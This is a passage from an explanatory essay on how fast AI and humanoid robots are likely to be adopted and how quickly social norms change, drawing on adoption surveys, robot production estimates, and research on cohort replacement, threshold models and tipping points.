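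The forecasts also concerned different kinds of success. Someone has to solve a mathematical problem only once, whereas Lyft needed millions of safe rides. Roboticists have also sometimes underestimated progress when predicting single demonstrations. For example, robots completed most of Benjie Holson's household challenges much sooner than he expected. So whether a task must be done once or dependably may matter more to a forecast than whether it is cognitive or physical.

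When a broad panel forecasts a result on a well-defined test, it is reasonable to expect that result somewhat sooner than the panel's median date. LEAP's 2030 date for eight-hour software tasks is a good candidate for this correction. Its 2050 date for AGI deserves a smaller one, because AGI requires dependable work in every desk job, and no forecast scored so far has covered anything similar. The AI Futures Project's dates probably need no such correction, since the project has already moved them in response to the same surprises. A company's date for robots in ordinary homes is best read as a "no earlier than" date, in Brooks's sense.

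These corrections should be modest because the record is short. Nearly all the evidence of underestimation comes from 2025 and 2026, so one burst of progress may account for most of it. The evidence on physical work comes largely from cars.

Timing also biases the sample, because a forecast that something will happen by 2040 can prove too slow at any time, but nobody can show that it was too fast until 2040 has passed. Any clear error so far in LEAP's long-range forecasts must therefore be an underestimate. Some of the panel's forecasts about new drugs and electricity use in 2030 and 2040 may prove too high, but it will take years to find out.

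## From a working system to widespread use

Knowing when a robot will first work is not enough to predict when ordinary people will encounter one. The date they encounter it usually matters more for social norms, because people learn what others do and expect mostly from daily life. Many norms therefore can't form until the technology is deployed. An office, for example, is unlikely to develop a rule about whether staff should use AI to check contracts, or admit to having done so, until some of them do it.

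### How new technologies spread

New products usually spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again, so a chart of the share of people using them looks like a stretched S. According to the economist Kevin Bryan, F. Stuart Chapin found this shape in 1928 when he plotted the spread of social innovations.

In the simplest S-curve, the number of users per non-user grows by the same factor every year. If 1% of people use a product and this ratio doubles yearly, 14% use it after four years, 72% after eight and 98% after twelve. A forecast based on the first four years would badly underestimate growth in the next four. Real adoption is often slower. Atkin (2014) cites a study of 265 adoption processes in the United States, most of which took 15 to 30 years.

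Cost slows adoption partly because of risk. Hall and Khan (2003) point out that buyers often can't recover what they spend on a new technology and don't know how much they will gain, so waiting can be the better choice. Suppose a machine costs $100,000 and is equally likely to be worth $160,000 or $60,000 to a firm. Buying now gains $10,000 on average. If a competitor's experience will reveal the true value within a year, the firm can wait and buy only if the machine is worth $160,000. Waiting gains $30,000 on average, minus whatever the firm loses by starting a year late, so every firm would like another to buy first.

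Reorganising work around a new machine can take much longer than buying it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan compares AI with the electrification of factories. At first, many owners just replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor. The bigger gains came decades later, when each machine had its own motor and owners could arrange the building around the flow of work. Narayanan expects AI's effects to unfold over decades too.

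Liability matters most where mistakes are serious. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years. Narayanan notes that forecasts now show radiology growing for decades, apparently not because of any known ability in which radiologists beat AI. He suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks. A list of tasks can leave out, for example, the need for someone to be accountable for a missed tumour.

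Habit is harder to measure, but some evidence suggests that starting to use AI is the hardest part. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, find that experienced users apply AI to more tasks, and that workers whose jobs include tasks well suited to AI are also more likely to use it for their other tasks. If people keep finding uses for AI after they learn it, their use will grow even if AI doesn't improve.

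### How many people use AI

A quarter of US businesses now use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures in IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026). Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in August 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week and 16% daily. A year earlier the figures were 45%, 23% and 10%, according to Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises*.

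Businesses and employees report such different figures for AI use mostly because firms vary so much in size. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) shows that firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of US firms but employ 56% of the workforce, and that large firms use AI most. Suppose a town has one firm of 900 people and nine smaller firms with 100 people between them. If only the large firm adopts AI, 10% of firms have adopted it, but 90% of workers have an employer that has. If half of the large firm's staff use it, 45% of workers are users. Of these figures, the share of workers who use AI is the most useful for understanding norms, because it comes closest to what people see their colleagues doing.

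The wording of survey questions also affects measured adoption. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services". It then asked about use in any business function, and the share of manufacturers answering yes jumped from about 5% to 12%. The rise from about 18% of all firms at the end of 2025 to 25% a year later is a fair measure of growth because both figures come from the new question.

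Firms have also become good at predicting their own short-term use of AI. According to a US government paper described by TechInformed (2026), over 20% of businesses expected in late 2025 to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were. In 2023, businesses expected their use to grow about twice as fast as it did.

### Compared with the computer and the internet

In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), Bick, Blandin and Deming asked Americans about AI in nearly the same words that government surveys had used for computers since 1984. They counted years from what they took to be the first mass-market product, which was the IBM PC for computers, the opening to commercial traffic for the internet, and ChatGPT for generative AI (AI that produces content such as text and images). The table combines their results with the St. Louis Fed's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024)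 and Bick, Blandin and Deming's quarterly series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* (2026).

| Technology | Start | Time to reach about 40% of people | Later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal computer | 1981 | 12 years | 66% after 20 years |
| Internet | 1995 | 5 years | 60% after 7 years |
| Generative AI | 2022 | 2 years | 62% after 3.5 years |

Generative AI's early lead over the computer came mostly from use outside work. At work, 27% of employees used generative AI two years after ChatGPT's launch, about the same as the 25% who used computers three years after the IBM PC. Outside work, the figures were 34% for generative AI and 5% for computers. Revised figures in the 2026 journal version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* show AI ahead at work too. By spring 2026, 45% of employed adults used generative AI for their jobs, according to *Generative Artificial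 Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (2026).

This comparison depends on the start dates. Three popular home computers went on sale in 1977, and counting from then would make the computer's spread look even slower. A bigger problem is that someone who wanted a computer in 1984 had to buy an expensive machine, while someone who wanted to try ChatGPT mostly needed a device and a connection they already had. Anthropic (2025) lists this existing infrastructure among the reasons AI spread fast, along with the fact that people can use it by typing or speaking.

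In the quarterly series, use among adults aged 18 to 64 rose from 44.6% in summer 2024 to 61.8% in spring 2026, so the ratio of users to non-users doubled, from 0.81 to 1.62, in 21 months. A rough forecast is that if the ratio keeps doubling at that rate, use will reach 80% around August 2028 and 90% in autumn 2030. Computers took more than 20 years to reach 80% of working-age Americans and the internet about 15, according to *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025). AI would take under six. The forecast assumes that nearly everyone will eventually adopt AI. If a fifth of adults never do, growth will slow well before 80%.

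### Wide use, shallow use

Trying AI a few times a year is a low bar for adoption. In four out of five occupations in the survey by Bick and colleagues, more than 20% of workers used generative AI, but no task had a usage rate above 70%. In most occupations, most workers still did their jobs without it. Similarly, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which uses Census data from around the start of 2026, reports that 57% of the firms that had adopted AI used it in three or fewer business functions.

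Few workers think AI has changed their workplace much. Gallup found in May 2026 that 65% of employees in organisations that had introduced AI said it had made them more productive, but only 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done. Some of the gain may not increase output. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) finds that Korean users saved 3.8% of their working time and used it to work at a slower pace instead of producing more.

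Averages also hide large differences between groups, which matter because people compare themselves with those around them. In August, 44% of US employees in technology used AI daily, compared with 8% to 17% in seven of the ten industries Gallup tracks. At one elite American college, 80% of students had adopted generative AI within two years of ChatGPT's launch. A norm about AI could therefore be well established among students or programmers while most nurses have had no reason to consider it. Use also differs between countries, and Korean workers use generative AI about twice as much as American workers.

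### How quickly factories could build humanoids

Once an AI model works, its developer can offer it to everyone with a phone, but a company must build every robot separately. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, Epoch AI, 2026) estimates how quickly production could grow if robots could do most manual work.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
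| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | about 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

The doubling time for humanoids is the least reliable. Growing from hundreds to thousands is much easier than growing from 500,000 to a million, and most buyers today want humanoids for research or publicity, since the robots can do little useful work. Denain and Rivière put more trust in the trend for four-legged robots, which companies already buy for inspection and security.

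Gearboxes are the tightest limit on supply. A motor spins fast but with little force, and a precision gearbox, or reducer, turns that speed into enough force to lift a limb. The humanoid in the Epoch AI estimate needs six gearboxes of one type and four of another. The world makes about three million of the first type a year and about two million of the second. Each supply is enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if nobody else buys any. Cameras, batteries and most other parts are plentiful.

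Going from 16,000 humanoids a year to the limit of 500,000 takes about five doublings. At the present rate of one doubling every six months, production would reach that limit around the end of 2027. If each doubling takes a year instead, production would reach 500,000 in mid-2030. By then the limit should be higher, because suppliers' current plans would roughly quadruple gearbox output by 2030.

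Poor hand dexterity is one of the main things that keep humanoids from being useful, but fixing it could make them harder to build in large numbers. Tesla's current Optimus design has about 50 actuators in each hand, and Denain and Rivière estimate that such designs could at least triple the number of gearboxes per robot. The same supply of gearboxes would then be enough for at most a third as many robots. Companies might avoid some of the extra gearboxes by using simple grippers with better software.

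Building factories adds further delay. With unlimited money, a company in China could probably build a factory and set up its production line in 6 to 9 months, although 10 to 12 is more usual. In the West it takes two years or more, or 6 to 10 months if the company converts an existing car plant. Producing ten million humanoids a year would require the floor space of about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas.

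### Lessons from wartime production

Denain and Rivière looked at wars to see how much a sudden need can speed up manufacturing. American fighter plane production grew by a quarter each year before demand from the Second World War arrived, then nearly tripled each year. The yearly growth factor for Soviet tank production rose from 1.3 to 1.9. In the cases they consider most comparable, the growth factor rose to between 1.4 and 2.2 times its previous level.

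Other cases fall outside that range. American synthetic rubber went from almost no growth to growing 4.65-fold a year, while the growth factor for the small piloted drones used in Ukraine rose only from 1.11 to 1.32. Wars are also an imperfect guide, because governments can order car makers to build tanks. But a robot that could do most manual jobs might attract more money than any wartime product did.

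Denain and Rivière's main scenario assumes that robots become capable enough to create this demand at the end of 2027. Historical growth rates would then take humanoid production to between 10 and 30 million a year by the end of 2030. After allowing for limits on factories and gearboxes, they consider 1.5 to 3 million a year clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million plausible, and think that more than 15 million would take unusual luck. The scenario is optimistic about robot skill, since the best robots in late 2026 still fail at many household tasks. If robots don't gain the necessary skills until 2030, most of the production growth will come later too.

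Even ten million robots a year is a small number compared with the number of people who do physical work, which Denain and Rivière put in the billions. Measured against one billion workers, it is one new robot per hundred people each year. If each robot lasted five years and production stayed constant, the total in use would level off at 50 million. If each robot worked around the clock and did the work of three people, they would replace 150 million workers, or 15% of that billion.

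But output might not stay constant. If it doubled every year after reaching ten million, factories would have built a billion robots by the seventh year. The number of robots in 2030 matters less for the long run than how many years the growth continues. That number matters more for near-term norms, because even if production reached the top of the plausible range, most people would have little contact with humanoids in 2030, except in the factories, warehouses and cities that got them first.

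### Brooks's four time scales

Rodney Brooks, whose own dated predictions about robots have mostly been cautious, thinks that people go wrong by confusing different rates of change. Brooks's *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* separates them as follows:

1. A new research idea takes 10 to 20 years to become a solid laboratory demonstration, and sometimes much longer. Major improvements may then appear every six months or so.
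2. Hype can spread within months. Brooks saw no advertisements for AI agents on San Francisco's buses in mid-2025, and soon afterwards they were on nearly every bus that advertised AI.
3. Going from a well-engineered product to mass adoption typically takes at least 20 years for software and longer for hardware.
4. Reshaping the world's economy takes more than 50 years of use at scale, as it did for electricity in homes and for shipping containers.

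Brooks has experienced the delay himself. In 1985 he and two researchers in Toulouse independently proposed that a robot could correct its map when it recognised a place it had already visited. He recounts in *Deployment at scale takes decades* that the idea took about thirty years to start becoming practical, helped by cheap chips. Self-driving cars have also been slow to reach widespread use since 1987, when he attended a talk that showed one on a motorway near Munich.

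His software example is less convincing. The free operating system Linux appeared in 1991, but Microsoft didn't adopt it until 2012. Microsoft sold a competing system, so its decision is a poor measure of how quickly useful software spreads.

A reader of the essay objected that these cycles are getting shorter and that AI might need 10 years where earlier technologies needed 20 to 50. Brooks replied that people had made the same "this time is different" mistake in all his examples. That is a reason for caution, but the reader is right about first use of software. The time to reach about 40% of people fell from 12 years for the computer to five for the internet and two for generative AI, and more than 60% of working-age Americans now use generative AI. Brooks may still be right about the economy, since so few employees think AI has transformed their work. AI's fast adoption also doesn't imply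 that robots will spread as fast, because people don't already own the necessary hardware.

### AI that speeds up its own spread

Past technologies could spread only as fast as people installed them, learned to use them and redesigned work around them. AI could do some of this itself. An AI agent that can rewrite a company's old software and train its staff would reduce the cost of reorganising. One that can do an entire office job might need little reorganisation, because the company could assign it work as it would a new employee. This is the best reason to think that Narayanan's comparison of AI with electric motors will fail, because motors could not do any of the work of redesigning factories.

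It would help less with liability and habit. A hospital may need a regulator's approval and its patients' trust before it lets AI treat anyone alone, and faster software doesn't provide either. Adoption is therefore likely to be fastest in work where one person can decide to use AI and bear the consequences. The survey by Bick and colleagues fits this, since workers in jobs with a lot of autonomy tend to use AI more than researchers predicted from their tasks, while clerical workers use it less than predicted.

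Denain and Rivière leave AI-directed production out of their estimates and assume that ordinary engineers and managers run the expansion. If AI matches top human experts before 2028, as the AI Futures Project thinks it may, that assumption will be wrong for most of the period. AI could then design robots that need fewer gearboxes, find suppliers and plan many factories at once. Construction and the delivery of machine tools would still take time. The American synthetic rubber industry took four years to grow from almost nothing to a large size, despite wartime urgency and huge government spending.

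Robots that build robots could remove more of the physical delay, but little of the benefit would come from saving labour on the assembly line. Even building ten million humanoids a year would take only about 40,000 to 120,000 factory staff, whom companies could train while building the factories. The larger gains would come if robots built the factories faster and made more gearboxes. That requires many capable robots already at work, so this feedback is likely to affect production in the 2030s much more than it affects the estimates for 2030.

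## How social norms change

Most evidence on how fast norms change comes from surveys that have asked the public the same questions for decades. The questions are mostly about what people think is right, but a norm also depends on what people believe others do and expect. This matters because private attitudes usually change slowly, while beliefs about other people can change within weeks.

### Two ways an average opinion can move

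The average opinion in a country can change because living people change their minds (within-person change), or because older generations die and younger ones with other views take their place (cohort replacement). To separate the two, researchers divide the population into generations and calculate two products for each one:

change in average = (change in share × average support) + (average share × change in support)

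"Share" is the generation's share of all adults, and each average is the midpoint between the values at the start and end of the period. Summed across generations, the first product gives the effect of replacement and the second gives the effect of people changing their minds.

Suppose a country has two generations, and a survey asks both whether they accept some new practice.

| Generation | Share of adults | Support |
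|---|---|---|
| Old | 40%, then 20% | 20%, then 30% |
| Young | 60%, then 80% | 60%, then 70% |

Overall support rises by 18 points, from 44% to 62%. The older generation's share of the population falls by 20 points, and its support averages 25%, so this subtracts 5 points. The younger generation's share rises by 20 points, and its support averages 65%, so this adds 13. Generational replacement therefore accounts for 8 points of the rise. The other 10 come from people changing their minds, since support rose by 10 points within each generation.

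Those 10 points are a net figure. The result would be the same if 15% of each generation had become supporters and 5% had stopped being supporters. Most surveys also sample different people each time, so researchers use changes in a generation's average to infer that people changed their minds. Immigration and uneven death rates can also change that average.

Social norms change slowly if the only cause is younger generations replacing older ones. Suppose nobody changes their mind, 1.5% to 2% of adults die each year, and the same number of young people reach adulthood. If support is 40 points higher among the new adults than among the people they replace, average support rises by 0.6 to 0.8 points a year, and a 20-point shift takes 25 to 33 years. A 40-point gap is large, and with a 20-point gap the same shift takes 50 to 67 years.

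The political scientist Ronald Inglehart estimated that a society's dominant values change 40 to 50 years after it becomes prosperous and secure. In his account, people form their basic values while young, so the first generation to grow up secure takes decades to become a large part of the adult population.

In 1972, 42% of Americans wanted to ban communist books from public libraries, but by about 2019 only a quarter did, according to The Economist's *Societies change their minds faster than people do*. This shift came almost entirely from generational replacement, as views within each generation hardly moved over those 47 years. People born before 1928, most of whom had favoured a ban, fell from 49% of respondents to none, while millennials, who strongly oppose one, rose from none to 36%. The Economist found that replacement mattered more than people changing their minds on six of the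 eight questions it examined. On average, the effect of replacement was about twice as large.

Support for racial discrimination in housing declined both because people changed their minds and because younger generations replaced older ones. Downey reports in *You Would Choose Now* that about 65% of Americans in 1973 favoured letting homeowners refuse to sell to someone because of race, compared with less than 20% in 2024. The differences between generations were large for people born between 1900 and 1960, but are small for those born later. Once the older generations have died, any further change will therefore have to come mostly from people changing their minds.

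People don't always tell interviewers what they believe, so some of this decline could be a change in what they feel able to say. That would still be a change in norms, though not in private attitudes. Downey thinks the changes in racial attitudes are mostly real, partly because interracial marriages became more common as opposition to them fell.

### How often adults change their minds

To see whether individuals change, researchers have to question the same people repeatedly. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) compared two theories using American surveys from 2006 to 2014 that interviewed each person three times over four years. The "active updating" theory holds that an experience can move a person's view to a new position, where it stays until something else moves it. The "settled dispositions" theory holds that people acquire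 a lasting tendency early in life, and their later answers only fluctuate around it.

The theories make different predictions about the third interview. Suppose someone answers "yes" in 2008 and "no" in 2010. If that person has updated, "no" is the best guess for 2012. If the person has a settled disposition and was wobbling, the two earlier answers are equally informative. Kiley and Vaisey therefore estimated how much weight each earlier answer deserves in predicting the third:

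predicted third answer = a + b × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]

A φ of 0.5 means both answers count equally, which fits settled dispositions. A φ near 1 means only the latest answer matters, which fits active updating. b measures how predictable people are overall, and a is a constant.

Of 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour, 75 showed no evidence of updating, and φ was between 0.5 and 0.6 for most of the full set. Updating was more common than usual on the question of whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after a rape. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer to it between the first and second interviews. If all these changes had been temporary fluctuations, about 129 people would have repeated their new answer in the third interview. Since 147 did, only about 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, seem to have changed their minds lastingly. No question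 showed lasting change in more than 5% of the sample.

These results are good evidence that lasting changes of mind are rare over a few years, but such changes could still matter over decades. If 1% of adults changed their minds every two years, all in the same direction, average opinion would move by 10 points in 20 years, or 0.5 points a year. That is nearly as fast as generational replacement would move it with a 40-point gap between generations. In practice some people move each way, so the net change is usually smaller.

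The method can also miss some changes. Careless or mistaken answers look like wobbling, which pushes φ towards 0.5. A shift that moves everyone equally doesn't affect φ, because the constant absorbs it. This might explain a disagreement about legalising marijuana. The Economist found that changed minds outweighed replacement, while Kiley and Vaisey attribute the recent change mainly to replacement. Both could be right if nearly everyone became slightly more favourable, although the two analyses also cover different periods.

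Changes in public behaviour were more likely to last than changes in private opinion. People who switched political party or started going to church tended to keep to the change, whereas those who switched between "liberal" and "conservative" tended to switch back. New churchgoers make friends who expect to see them the following week, but a change in political philosophy can go unnoticed. This suggests that a new norm is more likely to last if it involves behaviour other people can see.

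Young people do not consistently update their views more than older people do. Of the 108 questions with some sign of updating, 22 showed a clear difference by age. People under about 30 updated more on most of those 22, but older people updated more on eight, including whether ageing parents should live with their children. Kiley and Vaisey suggest that people may not form a clear view on such matters until they have to face them. If so, adults may be more open-minded about a situation that is new to everyone than about an old controversy.

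Changes in opinion may depend even more on generational replacement when people find the topic hard to discuss. In one study, 802 people from eight countries rated how difficult most of their compatriots would find it to discuss each of 56 questions that the World Values Survey had asked in those countries between 1981 and 2020. On the more difficult topics, which in most countries included abortion, euthanasia and suicide, year of birth alone tended to account for more of the pattern in people's answers to the World Values Survey, and changes within generations added less.

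Two plausible reasons are that views on such topics may be central to how people see the world, and that people who avoid a subject learn little about what others think of it. But the measure mixes the change in average opinion with long-standing differences between generations. If old and young have always disagreed on a topic, opinion can therefore seem to have shifted because younger generations replaced older ones, even if both groups have changed their views a lot. In American attitudes to homosexuality, for example, year of birth alone captures about two-thirds of the pattern that a fuller model explains, yet most of the rise in acceptance came from people changing their minds.

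### Same-sex marriage, the fast exception

Support for same-sex marriage in the United States rose much faster than replacement could have managed. The Economist gives these figures for two generations.

| Born | Support in 2004 | Support in about 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| 1928–1945 | 20% | 49% |
| After 1980 | 45% | 78% |

Support for same-sex marriage rose by about 30 points in both generations, and the gap between them grew only from 25 to 29 points. With a gap of that size and 1.5% to 2% of adults replaced each year, generational replacement alone would have raised overall support by roughly 6 to 9 points in 15 years. By about 2019, two-thirds of Americans supported same-sex marriage, and many of the older supporters had once opposed it.

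Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021), in *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships*, analysed Americans' answers to a survey question about sexual relations between two adults of the same sex. The share who answered "not wrong at all" rose from 11.8% in 1973 to 58.3% in 2018. About 58% of the rise came from people changing their minds, and 37% came from younger cohorts replacing older ones. The table splits the change into three periods to show when it accelerated.

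| Period | Effect of replacement (points) | Effect of changed minds (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1973–1991 | +4.8 | −4.6 |
| 1991–2002 | +4.9 | +9.6 |
| 2002–2018 | +8.2 | +21.0 |

Before 1991 average opinion hardly moved, because more accepting generations were entering the population while existing generations were becoming less accepting. The effect of generational replacement then grew modestly, from about 0.3 points a year in the first period to 0.5 in the last. The effect of people changing their minds went from −0.3 points a year to +1.3, which explains nearly all of the acceleration in average opinion.

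These figures are approximate. Kranjac and Wagmiller fit straight lines to the data, so the two parts don't add up exactly to the observed change. Their method also can't separate the effects of growing older from the effects of events. When they used all possible answers instead of only "not wrong at all", the split was closer, with changed minds accounting for 52% of the change and replacement for 45%.

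The reasons so many people changed their minds are less clear. Campaigners and the media increasingly presented the issue as one of equal rights instead of religious morality. More gay people came out, so more Americans knew that they had a gay friend, relative or colleague. Leading politicians, including President Obama, came to support same-sex marriage, and states began to legalise it. These developments happened over the same years, and Kranjac and Wagmiller don't claim to know how much each contributed.

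Kiley and Vaisey's results support the view that gay rights was an unusual issue. All six of their questions about it showed active updating, unlike most questions about race, gender or family. They attribute this to the amount of public attention the issue received, and point out that attention is limited, so only a few issues can change this way at once. Attitudes to same-sex marriage changed quickly under these favourable conditions, so they are a poor guide to how fast attitudes usually change.

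### When people wait for each other

Behaviour can change much faster than attitudes if people are waiting for others to act first. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter defines a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must do something before that person will do it too. He imagines 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Their thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each number. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window without waiting for anyone, which brings in the person with a threshold of 1. Those two bring in a third, and eventually all 100 are rioting.

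If someone whose threshold is 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody else is willing to join a single rioter. The riot ends with one rioter instead of 100, even though a survey of attitudes would find practically no difference between the two crowds.

In general, the share of people taking part in the next round equals the share whose thresholds are at or below the current level of participation. If 60% have joined and 70% have thresholds of 60% or less, participation rises to 70%. It stops rising when the two shares are equal. Granovetter lists many other uses for the model, including strikes, the adoption of new technologies and leaving a boring lecture. The model also fits norms. A worker who dislikes a rule against leaving the office before the boss may be willing to break it once five colleagues have, while a bolder worker needs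 to see only one colleague do so.

A group's average enthusiasm can therefore be a poor guide to what it will do. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) describes a group in which everyone has a threshold of 1. All of them are eager to act, but nobody will go first, so nobody acts. The crowd with thresholds from 0 to 99 is much less eager on average, yet everyone in it eventually takes part.

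But the model's extreme sensitivity depends on people following their thresholds exactly. Granovetter's paper included no empirical test, and real people are less consistent. When Macy and Evtushenko added a little randomness to each person's decisions in a simulation, most of the unpredictability disappeared. Someone with a threshold of 2 might join a single rioter on impulse, allowing the riot to grow past the point where Granovetter's second crowd stopped. Randomness can also lead someone to act first when no one otherwise would, especially in large groups. So one missing person is unlikely to hold up a change across a whole country, though it might in an office of 20. In both cases, a norm can still look stable until shortly before it collapses.

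### How large a minority needs to be

In Granovetter's model, a crowd acts only if someone is willing to go first. Researchers have also estimated how many determined people it takes to overturn a practice that everyone else follows. Earlier estimates ranged from 10% of a group, in computer simulations of language, to 30% or 40%, in research on women in leadership.

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues tested this with 194 people in ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, software paired group members at random and showed each pair a picture of a face. Both players typed a name for it, winning money if the names matched and losing money if they didn't. Players saw only their partner's choice and didn't know their group's size, but every group soon settled on one name.

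The experimenters then added people who always used a different name. In the five groups where this minority was below 25%, only 6% of the other players, on average, were using the new name by the end. In the five groups where it was 25% or more, most of the others switched. Between 72% and 100% of people adopted the new name when the minority was 25–27%, and everyone did when it was 31%. In one pair of groups, a single extra person in the minority made the difference between failure and success.

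A simple model explains why the change is so abrupt. Suppose each player remembers the last 12 encounters and uses whichever name was more common in them. If 15% of partners use the new name, a player has about a 1 in 1,500 chance of meeting it more than six times. If 25% use it, the chance is about 1 in 70. Each player who switches makes it more likely that others will meet the new name often enough to switch too. Below the tipping point, the few players who switch usually meet the old name again and go back to it.

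The 25% figure doesn't transfer directly to real norms, and Centola and colleagues don't expect it to be universal. In their model, the tipping point is higher if people remember more encounters, but it stays well below half. The players had no reason to care which name won, whereas people often feel strongly about norms and punish those who break them. Centola and colleagues calculate that a bias towards the old practice would raise the tipping point only slightly, but they didn't test this on people. Ten groups playing a naming game are good evidence that tipping points exist, but we can't infer much from them about where the tipping point lies for any particular norm.

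Tipping points could let cohort replacement change norms much faster. If 1.5% to 2% of adults are replaced each year and every newcomer is committed to a new practice, newcomers make up a quarter of adults after about 13 to 17 years. If the tipping point were 25%, the practice could then spread to everyone else. The norm could therefore change in about half the time that replacement alone would take to produce a majority. This is an optimistic case, since newcomers rarely all agree and often spend most of their time with people their own age.

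### Agreement that people can't see

A norm can be especially fragile when it rests on pluralistic ignorance, meaning that people misjudge what others think. For example, some landlords were willing to rent to unmarried couples but thought that many others weren't. Similarly, most white Americans in 1968 greatly overestimated how many other whites supported racial segregation. In such cases, the norm can change without anyone changing their mind, once people learn what others think.

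Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, tested this in Saudi Arabia, where husbands usually had the final word on whether their wives worked. They invited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh to sessions of 30 men from the same area. In an anonymous survey, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. But when the researchers offered rewards for guessing how many others in the room had agreed, about three-quarters guessed too low.

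The researchers then told a random half of the men the true number for their session. At the end, every man chose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. The sign-up rate was 23% among men who hadn't heard the true number and 32% among those who had. The whole increase came from men who had underestimated the others' support.

Three to five months later, the researchers phoned the men to ask what had happened since.

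| What the wife had done | Husband not told | Husband told |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a job outside the home | 6% | 16% |
| Had an interview for one | 1% | 6% |

The men who had heard the true number still believed that more of their neighbours supported women's work. However, the researchers found no significant increase in the number of wives with jobs outside the home. The sample was too small to rule one out, and changing a norm doesn't guarantee that an employer will have a vacancy. The results also depend on husbands' reports about their wives.

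A second experiment avoided that problem by recording women's own choices. A Saudi survey company offered about 300 women a day's work, either phoning people from home or interviewing them in shopping malls for 20% more pay. Of the women told nothing about men's views, 18% chose the malls, compared with 33% of those told that 82% of young married men in a national survey supported women working outside the home. The share who turned up for the mall job was 15% in the first group and 26% in the second.

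Bursztyn and colleagues also checked whether the men had just given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. In the national survey, some men only had to say how many statements on a list they agreed with, which hid their view of any particular one. Comparing lists with and without the statement about women's work put support at 80%, almost the same as when men were asked directly. So the agreement seems to have been real, and it seems to have stayed hidden because men avoided the subject. Men who rarely discussed it with friends and relatives made very large errors about others' views, compared with only small errors among those who often did.

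This is the fastest way to establish a new norm, but it works only where most people already support it. If most of the men had opposed women working, telling them so would probably have strengthened the norm against it. Most long-running surveys record only people's own views, so researchers can't use them to tell which norms could change this way.

### What a court ruling changes

People can also take a law or court ruling as a sign of what others think. In June 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled that same-sex couples had a right to marry in every state. Tankard and Paluck (2017) studied how people reacted in *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage*, and before the ruling they ran an experiment on what people expected the court to do. According to ABA Journal's *Supreme Court decision on gay marriage shapes perception of social norms*, more than 1,600 people took part,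 and different groups read different versions of an article about the case. People who read that a ruling in favour was likely thought other Americans were more supportive of same-sex marriage, and became more supportive themselves.

The Supreme Court's real ruling led people to believe that other Americans were more supportive of same-sex marriage than before, but it didn't change their own opinions. According to Behavioral Scientist's *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans’ Views Toward Abortion Change?*, Tankard and Paluck questioned the same 1,063 people five times between March 2015 and late July, four weeks after the ruling. A separate set of data showed the same pattern.

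Perceived norms can therefore move within weeks, much faster than attitudes usually do. Four weeks is too short to show whether attitudes would have followed, and later trends are inconclusive. In Kranjac and Wagmiller's data, acceptance of same-sex relationships rose from 49.3% in 2014 to 58.3% in 2018, or about 2.3 points a year. The average increase between 2004 and 2018 was 1.9 points a year, so the ruling may have added little to a change already under way.

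State laws legalising same-sex marriage seem to have affected anti-gay bias differently from the Supreme Court's national ruling. Massachusetts legalised same-sex marriage in 2004, and 34 other states followed before the Court legalised it in the rest. McGill Reporter's *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in U.S* describes research by Eric Hehman and others, who found that bias fell more sharply in states that passed such laws themselves. In the 15 states that hadn't, Inverse reports, bias had been falling before the national ruling but rose after it. Hehman suspects that people there felt the ruling threatened their values, and that the backlash later faded, but his data can't confirm either idea.

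This comparison can't show that the laws caused the faster decline, because states chose whether to legalise, and those where attitudes were already changing quickly were more likely to do so. The researchers accept that attitudes and laws may reinforce each other, according to Courthouse News. They also suggest that a local law may have more influence because people take it as a sign of what their neighbours think. A federal ruling is weaker evidence of that, and someone in a state that had refused to legalise could reasonably conclude that the judges disagreed with most people nearby.

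## How norms responded to earlier technologies

American attitudes to same-sex marriage changed without any new technology. In other cases, a norm changed after a new technology arrived, so researchers can estimate how many years the change took. The American sociologist William Ogburn called this delay "cultural lag" in 1922.

### Ogburn's cultural lag

Ogburn distinguished material things, such as machines and raw materials, from the customs, beliefs and laws people use to adjust to them. He argued that material conditions usually change first and that customs follow, sometimes decades later. In the meantime the old customs do harm. American settlers, for example, cleared forests freely when trees were plentiful, and the country kept this policy for at least 25 years after it should have begun conserving forests.

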